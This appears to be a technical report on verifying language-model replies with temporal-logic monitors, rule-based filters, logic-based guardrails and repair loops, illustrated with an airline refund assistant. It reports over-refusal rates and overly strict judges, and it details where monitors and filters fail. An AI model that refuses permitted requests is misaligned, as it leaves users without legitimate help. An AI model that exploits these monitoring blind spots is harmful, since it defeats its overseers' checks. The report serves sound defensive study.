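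Researchers can partly check whether a formula matches the text it translates. A solver can detect rules that contradict each other. A program can translate a formula back into ordinary language, formalize the result and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Several models can translate the same sentence, with the result chosen by majority vote. This works better when the models come from different families, because they tend to make different mistakes. Another language model can also evaluate the translation, though without any guarantee. Brunello and colleagues still call verifying meaning an open challenge, because standard theorem provers cannot compare a sentence with a formula.

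Even experts make mistakes when translating text into formulas. FOLIO is a widely used set of about 3,800 sentences with formulas written by people. A theorem prover filtered out examples whose formulas led to the wrong conclusion. Later reviewers still found a high rate of ambiguous and incorrect formulas in the part they examined, enough to skew the scores of models tested on it. One reason the filter missed errors is that wrong formulas can lead to right conclusions, as the misplaced brackets did.

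More encouragingly, the strongest reasoning models translate well when given the vocabulary. ARc's answer check meets this condition because the policy model fixes the variables beforehand. The ability to choose a good vocabulary is harder to assess, and Brunello and colleagues found no work that evaluates it directly. This suggests that human vetting is most useful for the policy model, where one bad variable can distort every later check.

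### Rules that span a conversation

ARc checks one answer at a time, but many rules concern the order of events. A shop may want its assistant never to ship a product before the customer has paid. Whether a message breaks that rule depends on what came earlier.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, can express such rules. It adds signs for time to "and", "or" and "not", including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", which means now or at some later step. Suppose the airline wants its assistant to give a decision, sooner or later, whenever a passenger asks for a refund:

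□(asked ⇒ ◇decided)

Software can monitor this rule without rereading the whole conversation each time. In a method called formula progression, it rewrites the formula after every turn so that only the remaining obligation is left:

- A fact becomes True if it holds in this turn, and False if it doesn't.
- ◇φ becomes "φ, progressed, or else ◇φ". Either φ comes true now, or it still has to happen later.
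- □φ becomes "φ, progressed, and also □φ". φ must hold now and in every later turn.

For a short conversation, the rule changes like this:

| Turn | Event | Facts that hold | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passenger says hello | none | □(asked ⇒ ◇decided) |
| 2 | The passenger asks for a refund | asked | ◇decided ∧ □(asked ⇒ ◇decided) |
| 3 | The assistant asks for a booking number | none | ◇decided ∧ □(asked ⇒ ◇decided) |
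| 4 | The assistant states that a refund is due | decided | □(asked ⇒ ◇decided) |

At turn 2, "asked" becomes True, so the assistant must eventually decide. "Decided" is still False, so ◇decided remains as an obligation alongside the original rule. At turn 4, "decided" becomes True and the obligation is removed.

If the formula shrinks to False, the verdict is "violated", and nothing later can change it. The rule □¬(card number shown) shrinks to False as soon as the assistant prints a card number. If the formula shrinks to True, the verdict is "satisfied". The rule ◇(assistant identified as software) shrinks to True once the assistant has identified itself as software. Otherwise, the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet".

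The refund rule always gets this third verdict. Standard LTL describes sequences that never end, so a decision can always come later and the passenger can always ask again. Real conversations end. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite sequences, with four verdicts. After turn 2, the refund rule is "currently violated", meaning that it is broken if the passenger hangs up now, but a decision would still repair it. After turn 4, it is "currently satisfied". The other two verdicts are permanent violation and permanent satisfaction.

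To reach these verdicts, their software progresses the formula twice, once as if the conversation had just ended and once as if it will go on. A solver then checks whether any continuation could change the outcome. This check also detects early when a formula can no longer be satisfied. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to decide eventually and another forbids it from ever deciding. Progression alone leaves ◇decided ∧ □¬decided, which is not literally False, so the verdict stays open for as long as the assistant avoids deciding. The solver finds immediately that no continuation can satisfy both rules.

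The standard alternative is to build a machine in advance with a state for every situation the rule distinguishes. For large formulas, building the machine can take so long that it never finishes. On rules without arithmetic, the progression method handled 18% more test problems than the standard one, though it took about twice as long on problems that both handled. Winkler and colleagues ran these tests on data such as business records, where the facts at each step are already known. In a conversation, something has to extract those facts from the text first.

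### TRAC: a model labels, logic judges

TRAC, the method in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), uses a language model as a labeler to decide which facts hold at each step. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether the agent has just picked up the knife, and formula progression uses the answers to reach a verdict. TRAC also records the steps that led to each verdict, so a person can trace a violation to its source. It needs only the inputs and outputs of the system under test.

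Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is logically sound. If it returns "violated", no continuation can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can break it. The proof assumes that the labeler never assigns a wrong fact or misses a relevant one.

No real labeler is perfect. The researchers measured six language models in three simulated environments:

- **Trucks**, in which an agent plans package deliveries: 77% to 79% of labels were correct.
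- **TextWorld**, a cooking game played in text: 87% for the smallest model, Qwen-7B, and 98% or 99% for the others.
- **ScienceWorld**, a text game about school experiments: 98% or 99%.

Even at 98% accuracy, a conversation that needed 50 labels would have no labeling mistakes only about 36% of the time, if errors were independent. Some mistakes would be harmless, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a conversation that contains any. In the trucks environment, the largest models labeled no better than the smallest, so using a larger model doesn't always reduce errors.

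TRAC still did better than the usual alternative of giving a language model the whole record and the rules and asking it for the violations. The records came from several language-model agents told to follow rules such as "examine an item right after taking it" or "measure the temperature of substance B before putting it in a box". The researchers scored each method over 40 runs by F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that are reported. TRAC with a language model as labeler had the highest scores in all three environments. Even with small labelers, TRAC beat the largest models working alone as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

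The comparison somewhat favors TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues defined the right answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels, and for two environments they translated the rules into LTL by hand. The judges read the rules in English, so a judge that follows them loses points where the English differs slightly from the formula. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the judges didn't reliably improve even when they were given the correct facts for every step. They seem to have trouble keeping track of events over time.

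Language models can also do some of the translation into LTL. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had models turn plans written in English and their expected behavior into formal descriptions that software could compare. GPT-5's verdicts reached an F1 score of 96.3% on a simplified set of problems.

*LogiDebrief* already applies a related design to real conversations between people. It combines a language model with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, to check whether 9-1-1 call-takers in Nashville followed procedure. Human reviewers could cover only a small part of the calls. The language model identifies the type of emergency and which conditions applied, and the logic checks the call against the requirements for that case.

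### How judges fail on long records

Alamdari and colleagues built artificial records from random events, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", to find out what makes the judges fail. Recognizing the facts in these records is trivial, so any mistake must come from reasoning about time. The judges had to decide whether a whole record satisfied either a simple rule, that A happens and B happens some time later, or a complex rule that branched into sixteen possible sequences of events.

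They then made the task harder in three ways. First, they widened the gap between the relevant events from 1 step to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 steps and ended up close to guessing, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models declined too. The results were similar when the researchers raised the number of rules from 1 to 20, and when they described more objects in each step. Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, didn't reliably help.

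The models that Alamdari and colleagues list, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and they worked without tools. Newer models would probably stay accurate at greater lengths, and a model that can run code could write its own small monitor, which the researchers leave for future work. Progression would still have the advantage of making no mistakes at any length, provided the labels are correct.

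### Stepping in before a violation

A monitor that reports a leaked card number after the passenger has seen it comes too late. Alamdari and colleagues therefore extended TRAC to predict violations. At each step, the software samples several possible continuations from the model, three steps ahead, and runs them through the monitor. The share that breaks a rule is the estimated risk. If the risk passes a threshold, the software steps in, and the researchers tried three ways of doing so:

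- **Resampling:** the model writes five versions of its next step, and the software keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **A reminder:** the software puts what remains of the threatened rule into plain language and adds it to the prompt. For the airline after turn 2, it might be "You still owe this passenger a decision."
- **Substitution:** another model chooses the next step. In the experiment, this was a copy of the same model with instructions to follow the rules and no mention of the task.

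In 40 runs per method in each environment, predictive monitoring lowered the rate of violations, and the agents did about as well at their tasks as before. At least one of the three methods helped for every combination of model and environment. None is a safe default, so an operator has to test which one suits its system.

The forecasts are fairly rough. The sampled continuations contain no new outside input, so for an airline they would leave out whatever the passenger says next. Sampling also requires running the model many more times at each step. The soundness theorem covers detecting violations, not predicting them. An operator that wants a stronger safeguard can run the monitor on each draft before sending it and hold back any that would turn a rule to False, which would stop every such draft if the labeler were perfect.

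## What do rule-based filters do, and how well do they work?

A rule-based filter can find the card number that the formal check missed in the airline's draft, because a run of sixteen digits is easy to search for. Other rules that look just as simple, such as "no medical advice", are much harder to apply.

### What a rule tests and what it does

Most rules test one of four things:

| What the rule tests | Example |
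|---|---|
| An exact pattern | Three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits (a US Social Security number) |
| A word list | Any of the words "password", "secret" or "token" |
| A data format | The field "refund due" holds "true" or "false" and nothing else |
| A policy over labeled facts | The user asks about a symptom, and the reply gives a diagnosis |

Engineers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a notation in which `\d` stands for any digit, so the Social Security pattern becomes `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`. A filter checks a data format after the model has written its output, whereas constrained decoding can enforce the format while the model writes. The policy rule needs a labeler to decide whether the two facts hold.

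When a rule applies, the filter can respond in several ways. The airline might use these:

- **Block:** if the draft contains a card number, send a fixed refusal instead.
- **Redact:** replace the card number with a placeholder and send the rest.
- **Rewrite:** change "http://" at the start of a link to "https://", so that the link uses encryption.
- **Append:** if a message about a refund lacks the required 60-day notice, add it.
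- **Escalate:** if the passenger mentions a lawyer, hold the draft for a member of staff.

None of these rules checks whether the refund decision is right. If the filter only redacts the card number, the passenger still reads that no refund is due.

### How NeMo Guardrails runs its rules

NeMo Guardrails is an open toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, which calls each guardrail a "rail". NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* sets out five stages, some of them optional:

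1. **Input.** Rails allow, alter or reject the user's message.
2. **Retrieval.** If the system looks things up in a document store, rails filter the passages before they enter the prompt.
3. **Dialog.** Rails steer the conversation, which leads to a reply.
4. **Execution.** Rails control which outside tools the system may run, and check what goes into and comes out of them.
5. **Output.** Rails allow, alter or reject the reply.

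The operator writes pattern rules as regular expressions in a configuration file. According to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, if a pattern matches the user's message or the reply, the software answers "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and stops. If a pattern matches a retrieved passage, the software removes only that passage. One sample rule blocks any user message that contains the word "password". It would falsely reject a customer's message that says "I forgot my password". It would also falsely accept a message about "passwords", because the pattern matches only the exact word.

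NeMo can find personal data by calling Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a small language-processing model. NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* describes two options for the operator. "Detect" refuses the whole message, and "mask" hides the sensitive part and continues processing. In one of the toolkit's two engines, masking rails run one after another, so each rail receives the text with any earlier changes included.

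Designers also have to decide what happens when a filter itself fails. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 state that output rails on streamed replies "fail closed", which means a crashed check doesn't count as a pass.

### Rules about characters and rules about meaning

A rule about characters gives the same verdict on the same text every time, and anyone can work out that verdict by hand. The card-number rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, which is part of the company's data-protection software, requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test. The test is a checksum, a sum that exposes most mistyped numbers. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number often used as an example, it works like this:

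1. Start from the right and double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any doubled digit that has gone above 9. There are none here.
3. Add up all the digits: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, as 30 is.

About one in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn checksum, the standard test for card numbers. A filter that uses it therefore avoids flagging roughly 90% of the order numbers and tracking codes that happen to have the right length. The simple card patterns listed in *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) don't include this test, so they match any unbroken run of 13 to 19 digits.

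The checksum has a cost, though. If the model gets one digit of a real card number wrong, the total is no longer a multiple of 10, and the filter lets the other fifteen digits through. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, handle this by splitting the work. Their detector flags anything that the surrounding words present as a card number, valid or not, and leaves the checksum to a later step. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

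The rule "no medical advice" has no such procedure. "Two a day is fine" is medical advice if it refers to tablets, but not if it refers to checked bags. A labeler has to decide which is meant, and if the labeler is wrong, the rule is misapplied.

A character rule can be predictable and still be wrong, as the password example showed. Such rules also catch accidents much better than they stop people who try to get around them.

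### How well filters find personal data

Personal data is a good test of rule-based filters because some of it has a fixed form and some doesn't. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on 100 artificial resumes containing 900 pieces of personal data. One filter used only regular expressions and the name of each resume's owner. It caught 88.9% of the data in a median of 0.20 milliseconds. It found every email address, phone number, street address and date of birth, but missed all 100 of the references' names, because it wasn't given them and they have no fixed pattern to match.

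Three filters that added a name-recognition model caught everything, in 13 to 38 milliseconds. The language model that would receive the text typically takes over nine seconds to reply, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone. The perfect score is less impressive because the resumes all had the same layout and the generator drew the references from just five names. Yashwant and colleagues also had to add a list of exceptions because the name-recognition model had mistaken the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

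Messier text gives worse results. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports Presidio's precision, the share of masked items that really were personal data, and its recall, the share of personal data that it masked. On two datasets, both were perfect for email addresses but ranged from 0.52 to 0.62 for locations. For dates, recall was 1.00 but precision was only 0.13, so about seven of every eight masked dates were not personal data, and an airline assistant with that filter would hide the passenger's flight dates.

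Operators can raise the minimum score Presidio needs to report a detection, which NeMo sets at 0.2 by default. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that these scores are rough weights assigned by each detector. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance of being right, and operators have to find a good threshold by testing.

The lowest published figure comes from *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which merged ten datasets and ran eight systems on a sample. Presidio came first with an F1 score of just 0.14 out of 1. That score needs careful reading, because about a quarter of the labeled items were financial terms from company filings, such as revenue, which few people would call personal data, and a detection counted only if its category and its exact start and end matched the label.

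Hsu and Berlin show how much such scores depend on definitions. One widely used dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the data under a stricter definition that required supporting context. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, 59% to 86% of the items labeled under either definition were labeled only under the original one. A filter that ignored all of these items would be penalized heavily under the old labels but not under the new ones. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of the disputed cases they reviewed, so the stricter definition isn't obviously right either.

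Some products combine both kinds of rule under one name. In Amazon's guardrails, custom regular expressions match patterns, but the built-in filter for personal data is a machine-learning system that can mislabel text. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes this filter as probabilistic.

### Adding a language-model judge

Fixed rules may miss problems that depend on context, so one remedy is to add a language model as a second check. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. AgentTrust checks the commands that an AI agent is about to run, such as deleting a file, so its error rates may not carry over to prose. It has 170 rules and four verdicts: allow, warn, block, and review, which passes the command to a person or a second policy. If several rules match, AgentTrust applies the most severe verdict. If nothing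 looks risky, it allows the command unless the operator has changed that default.

Yang tested the system on an internal set of 300 scenarios and on 630 more written separately from the rules. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. In the combined system, a "block" from the rules was final. For every other command, the system used the more severe of the rules' verdict and the judge's. In the table, "missed" is the share of dangerous commands that the system let through, with or without a warning. "False alarms" is the share of safe commands that received any verdict other than "allow".

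| System | Internal set: missed / false alarms | Median time | Independent set: missed / false alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain list of 50 patterns | 88.4% / 0.0% | 0.05 ms | 85.2% / 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
| Judge alone | 2.3% / 7.5% | 1,345 ms | 1.7% / 3.2% | 1,271 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules alone | 5.4% / 2.3% | 1.72 ms | 6.4% / 2.1% | 2.04 ms |
| Rules and judge | 0.8% / 9.0% | 1,461 ms | 0.3% / 4.8% | 8.6 ms |

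A short list of patterns never raised a false alarm but missed most of the dangerous cases. Good coverage takes many rules, and people have to keep writing them. An early version of AgentTrust with 22 rules gave the right verdict on 44.3% of the internal set, and the next version, which added 46 rules, reached 94.0%.

The judge nearly eliminated missed violations but more than doubled the false alarms, because it can only make a verdict stricter. It can catch a dangerous command that the rules allowed, but it can't clear a safe one that they stopped, and it adds false alarms of its own. Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 often flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the project.

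Overall accuracy on the independent set fell from 95.4% to 90.5%. Yang attributes this to safe commands outnumbering dangerous ones, but the set contains 188 safe commands and 344 dangerous ones. At the reported rates, the judge caught about 21 more dangerous commands and raised about 5 more false alarms, which should have increased accuracy. The drop must come mainly from commands that deserved only a warning but got a harsher verdict, or from dangerous commands that were sent to review instead of being blocked, and an operator may not mind either error very much.

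The median time of 8.6 milliseconds is also misleading, because more than half of the commands in the independent set are dangerous and the rules block most of those within a few milliseconds, without the judge. Commands that reach the judge take about 1.6 seconds on average. In ordinary use, most commands are safe, so most would have to wait for the judge.

The rules probably look better here than they would on new commands, because when an independent scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Even so, adding the judge to the rules seems worth the extra false alarms where a mistake is irreversible, such as on a live database. Consulting the judge less often may keep most of the benefit with fewer false alarms. In a small trial on the internal set, Yang consulted it only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction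 in missed violations, with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

Yang also tested NeMo Guardrails, using a rail that uses DeepSeek-V3 to classify commands as safe or unsafe. It wrongly flagged 98.4% of the safe commands in the independent set. Yang attributes this to NeMo's design, which is meant for chatbots. But the same model wrongly flagged only 3.2% when Yang queried it directly with a different prompt, so the prompt or the setup may well be responsible.

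### Logic over labeled facts

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built a filter that, like TRAC, leaves the verdict to logic, but its labels are probabilities. The researchers wrote the policy by hand with help from GPT-5.5 and checked it manually. The main version has 16 predicates about the request and the reply. In simplified form, two of its rules are:

- Unsafe compliance: the request is harmful, and the reply gives harmful instructions.
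- Over-refusal: the request is harmless despite a sensitive topic, and the reply refuses.

The filter works in five steps:

1. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, writes a draft.
2. The software asks Phi-3 whether each predicate is true and reads the probabilities of the next tokens "True" and "False". The label is P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False)).
3. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, calculates how probable it is that each rule applies.
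4. If any unsafe-compliance rule is above 0.5, the system recommends refusing or rewriting. If none is, but an over-refusal rule is above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft.
5. Phi-3 writes the final reply with this recommendation in its prompt.

Phi-3's draft refused to answer the test question "How do I blow up a balloon?" The labels were 0.867 for "the reply refuses" and 0.621 for "the context is harmless". Their product is about 0.54, so the system recommended answering. However, multiplying can prevent a rule from applying even when each fact is probably true. For example, if two facts each have a probability of 0.7, the product is only 0.49.

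The test was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A separate language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, graded the replies:

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12 |
| Phi-3 with the policy in its prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 15 |
| Phi-3 as judge, then repair | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33 |
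| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30 |

PL-Guard let through one unsafe answer and refused 36 safe requests, while the judge let through 12 unsafe answers and refused 13 safe requests. Chatterji and colleagues consider an unsafe answer the worse error, which is fair for this kind of prompt. But they ran the judge at only one level of strictness, so a stricter judge might have produced the same balance of errors without any logic.

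The grading is uncertain too. The researchers also used a simple grader that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It put over-refusal at 34.0% for PL-Guard and 98.8% for Phi-3 with the policy in its prompt. Qwen's grades put the same Phi-3 setup at 33.2%. Searching for phrases is a poor way to detect refusals because a polite caveat can contain the same words. Qwen's grades are probably more accurate, but no person checked the full set.

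PL-Guard's main advantage is that its records show where a mistake happened. One unsafe prompt asked how to get another person's official record. The labeler gave "the request is harmful" a probability of 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" 0.107. Their product is about 0.006, so the system kept the draft's advice, which directed the user to the right government office. The logic was correct, but the labels had missed the privacy risk. The researchers suggest adding predicates for other people's records and for permission to see them. (They also concede that sending someone to the proper office is arguably safe.)

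Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 reduced the unsafe answers from four to one, but a further increase to 24 changed neither error rate.

### When the order of the rules changes the verdict

Many guardrails give a language model the whole policy as a list in plain English instead of encoding it in logic. The operator can then change a rule without retraining the model. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether such guardrails apply the list.

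The first test put the same rules in a different order, which should not change the verdicts. DynaGuard-8B, a fast guardrail that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, lost 7.4 points of accuracy, falling from 81.65% to an average of 74.23% over three orderings. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, lost 2.8 points. With its reasoning mode on, its average accuracy barely changed, but only about 89% of its individual verdicts were consistent across orderings. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points, which also shows sensitivity to rule order.

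Then they took content that broke a rule and deleted that rule, which made the content acceptable. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for the same model with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B seems to have relied largely on a general notion of harm learned in training instead of the operator's rules. That would be a serious problem for the airline, whose refund rules have little to do with harm.

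Ordinary code doesn't have this weakness. AgentTrust's engine checks every rule and takes the most severe verdict, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. The order of NeMo's masking rails can matter, but the operator sets it in the configuration file, and its effect is the same every time.

Li and colleagues trained a guardrail, LPG-4B, on varied rule lists to prevent such shortcuts. On a hard benchmark with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it was right 72.2% of the time, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%. Before relying on a guardrail like this, an operator can run both tests on their own policy. Shuffling the rules should change no verdicts, and deleting a rule should change only the verdicts that depended on it.

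## How do the two checks work together, and what if they conflict?

The filter can remove the card number from the airline's draft, but it can't correct the refund decision. For that, the pipeline has to send the draft back to the model with an explanation.

### The repair loop

For the airline, one round of repair goes like this:

1. The solver finds that the claim "no refund is due" contradicts rule 4 and the facts stated in the draft.
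2. A program puts this into plain language: "The policy grants a refund if the delay was over 3 hours, the passenger did not travel, and the request came within 90 days. Your draft states all three facts but denies the refund."
3. The program adds this message to the original question and the failed draft, and the model writes a new draft.
4. The pipeline translates and checks the new draft from the beginning, since the model may have changed any part of it.

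The loop ends when a draft passes, when the model has used up its attempts, or when the case goes to a person. HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a sample program that works this way. It checks every rewrite and stores the findings and prompts from each round so a person can later trace how the program reached its final answer.

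Rewriting the draft isn't always the right response. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* also lists asking the user for clarification and falling back to a default reply as options. If a draft leaves out the date of the request, the airline should ask the passenger for it, because the model doesn't know the date and might invent one.

Designers also have to decide what happens after the last failed attempt. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that checks each call to a model against a "contract", a list of conditions on the input and the output. The software limits the number of attempts and keeps all earlier error messages in the prompt so that the model doesn't repeat its mistakes. If every attempt fails, the software can return either a safe default or the model's unverified output. Returning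 the unverified output keeps the system running, but a draft that has failed several times is more likely than most to be wrong. An airline should probably send such cases to staff.

A strict checker also sends many correct drafts back for rewriting. ARc, Amazon's formal check, passed only about 15% of correct answers at its default setting. Rewriting may help if the wording was ambiguous, but it can also introduce errors into a correct answer.

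### Where the feedback comes from

A simpler loop would leave out the solver and ask the model to review its own draft. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on this idea and found no convincing evidence that it worked on general tasks. Some positive results came from systems that used the correct answers to decide which drafts to revise, which nobody can do in practice. Others started from weak prompts, so the first drafts were worse than they needed to be.

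Models revised well when reliable feedback came from outside, such as from a program that runs code or a logical reasoner. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lay in finding the error rather than fixing it. Self-review worked in a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, if a model has to name politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately.

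Later work supports a weaker version of this conclusion. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but that training can teach them to do it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that, on realistic examples, outside feedback raised the rate at which models fixed flawed replies from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

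In the most recent test, *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gave five models 200 pairs of small programs. The two programs in each pair behaved identically, and the models had to prove it step by step. The first proof passed in 56.4% of cases. After feedback from a solver and other checks, with at most two rounds of full revision, 79.7% passed. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%.

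Some of this gain came from fixing formatting rather than reasoning, since 126 of the 303 proofs that the models repaired had failed at first because the software couldn't read their format. The counts also imply that about 70 of the 564 proofs that passed at first ended up failing, probably because the procedure also had models replace unproved assumptions with fuller arguments, which could contain new errors. A pipeline should therefore keep any version that has passed and discard later versions that do worse.

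Wang and colleagues also asked each model to judge individual claims from its own proofs. The models agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time, which suggests that current models are much better at finding their own errors than those in the 2024 survey, although most of the claims were true. The models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do.

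### What to tell the model

Suppose the airline's model writes, "You get a refund for any delay over 3 hours." The pipeline could send back three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Message to the model | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | "This answer is wrong." | Where the mistake is and why |
| Broken rule | "A refund is due only if the passenger did not travel." | Which part of the answer breaks the rule |
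| Counterexample | "A passenger whose flight was 4 hours late, but who took it, gets no refund." | The general rule behind this case |

A counterexample is easy to understand, but the model may correct only that case. It could add an exception for passengers who travelled and still omit the 90-day limit. Some systems combine several kinds of feedback. In Samdaliri and Yao's *PACE*, where a model writes rules for a firewall, the feedback includes the broken requirement, the network address where the conflict occurs, and a way to fix it.

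Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of feedback and different checkers in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*. They gave models sets of requirements for a short piece of text, such as an email address. The model had to write text that met every requirement or report that no such text could exist. In one impossible set, the address must contain exactly one "@", end with a period, and have no period after the "@".

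There were 340 sets, of which 57 were impossible. Chen and colleagues tested four ways of checking the answers:

- **No checker:** the model answers once.
- **Python:** a short program for each requirement tests the model's text. It can't confirm that no suitable text exists.
- **Solver:** formulas express the requirements, so a solver can prove that a set is impossible. But it often runs out of time on requirements such as correctly nested parentheses.
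- **Hybrid:** Python tests the text, and the solver tests any claim that a set is impossible.

The model had up to five attempts when it had a checker, and all the checkers gave their most detailed feedback. The first figure in each cell of this table is the share of possible sets for which the model wrote valid text, and the second is the F1 score for spotting impossible sets.

| Model | No checker | Python | Solver | Hybrid |
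|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.4% / 59.8% | 74.6% / 55.7% | 74.6% / 78.8% | 77.7% / 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% / 63.6% | 91.5% / 65.2% | 89.8% / 86.9% | 92.2% / 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% / 58.5% | 84.8% / 57.9% | 89.8% / 86.4% | 91.9% / 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% / 34.3% | 45.9% / 41.2% | 46.6% / 78.2% | 57.2% / 87.1% |

The hybrid did best on both measures for every model. This is good evidence for combining checkers with different strengths, although part of the improvement over "no checker" comes from the extra attempts.

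The next table compares three levels of feedback within the hybrid. "Failed answers" are the model's rejected answers from earlier rounds, which Chen and colleagues call counterexamples.

| Model | Bare failure | Failed answers shown | Failed answers and broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% / 67.2% | 78.1% / 81.8% | 77.7% / 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% / 65.9% | 90.1% / 91.7% | 92.2% / 94.6% |
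| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.9% / 71.4% | 90.8% / 90.8% | 91.9% / 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% / 65.1% | 51.9% / 85.8% | 57.2% / 87.1% |

Detailed feedback made little difference to the three stronger models when they were writing valid text, as they did about as well by trying again without it. It helped much more with impossible sets. Several failed answers give a model some evidence that no answer works, but a model told only that its answer is wrong may keep guessing.

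Chen and colleagues wrote the checkers for these two tables by hand. When language models wrote the checkers, the best combinations still produced valid text at over 95% of the rate with handwritten ones. The best F1 score for spotting impossible sets fell further, to about 88% of the handwritten score, largely because models write solver formulas less reliably than Python. Chen and colleagues also warn that no feedback can fix cases where the answer and the checker are both wrong but consistent with each other.

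Models don't make full use of even excellent feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with access to the correct answers wrote the feedback, with the final answer masked, and other models had up to ten attempts at each question. On a set of hard contest problems from 2024, Llama-4-Maverick answered 73.3% correctly with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Accuracy then leveled off below what the models would have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option they had already been told was wrong.

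The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that newer models use feedback better. A limit of three or four attempts still looks reasonable. An operator can record how often each extra round fixes a failing draft and adjust the limit.

### When the filter contradicts the proof

Suppose the loop works and the model writes a corrected draft: "Your flight had a delay of 4 hours. You did not travel, and your request reached us after 30 days. A refund is due to your card", followed by the card number. The formal check passes it. The filter then removes the number and adds the notice that its other rule requires. The passenger reads:

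"Your flight was delayed by 4 hours. You did not travel, and we received your request after 30 days. You are due a refund to your card. The deadline for refund requests is 60 days."

The last sentence contradicts the airline's 90-day policy. This passenger still gets the right decision, but if they believed the notice, they might not claim for another flight delayed 75 days ago. Neither stage has malfunctioned. The solver's proof covers only the draft it received, not any later edit.

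Running the formal check again on the finished message may not catch the problem. The notice could become this formula:

days > 60 ⇒ ¬refund due

For this passenger, "days" is 30, so the condition "days > 60" is false. An "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic, and the result for the whole message is "valid".

To find the error, the solver has to test the notice as a statement about all passengers, without this passenger's facts. It then finds a counterexample in which a passenger faced a 4-hour delay, didn't travel, and requested a refund after 75 days. The policy grants that refund, but the notice denies it. The verdict is still only "satisfiable", because the notice is correct in other cases, such as a request after 100 days. A pipeline that blocks only "invalid" text would therefore release the notice.

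### Keeping the proof valid

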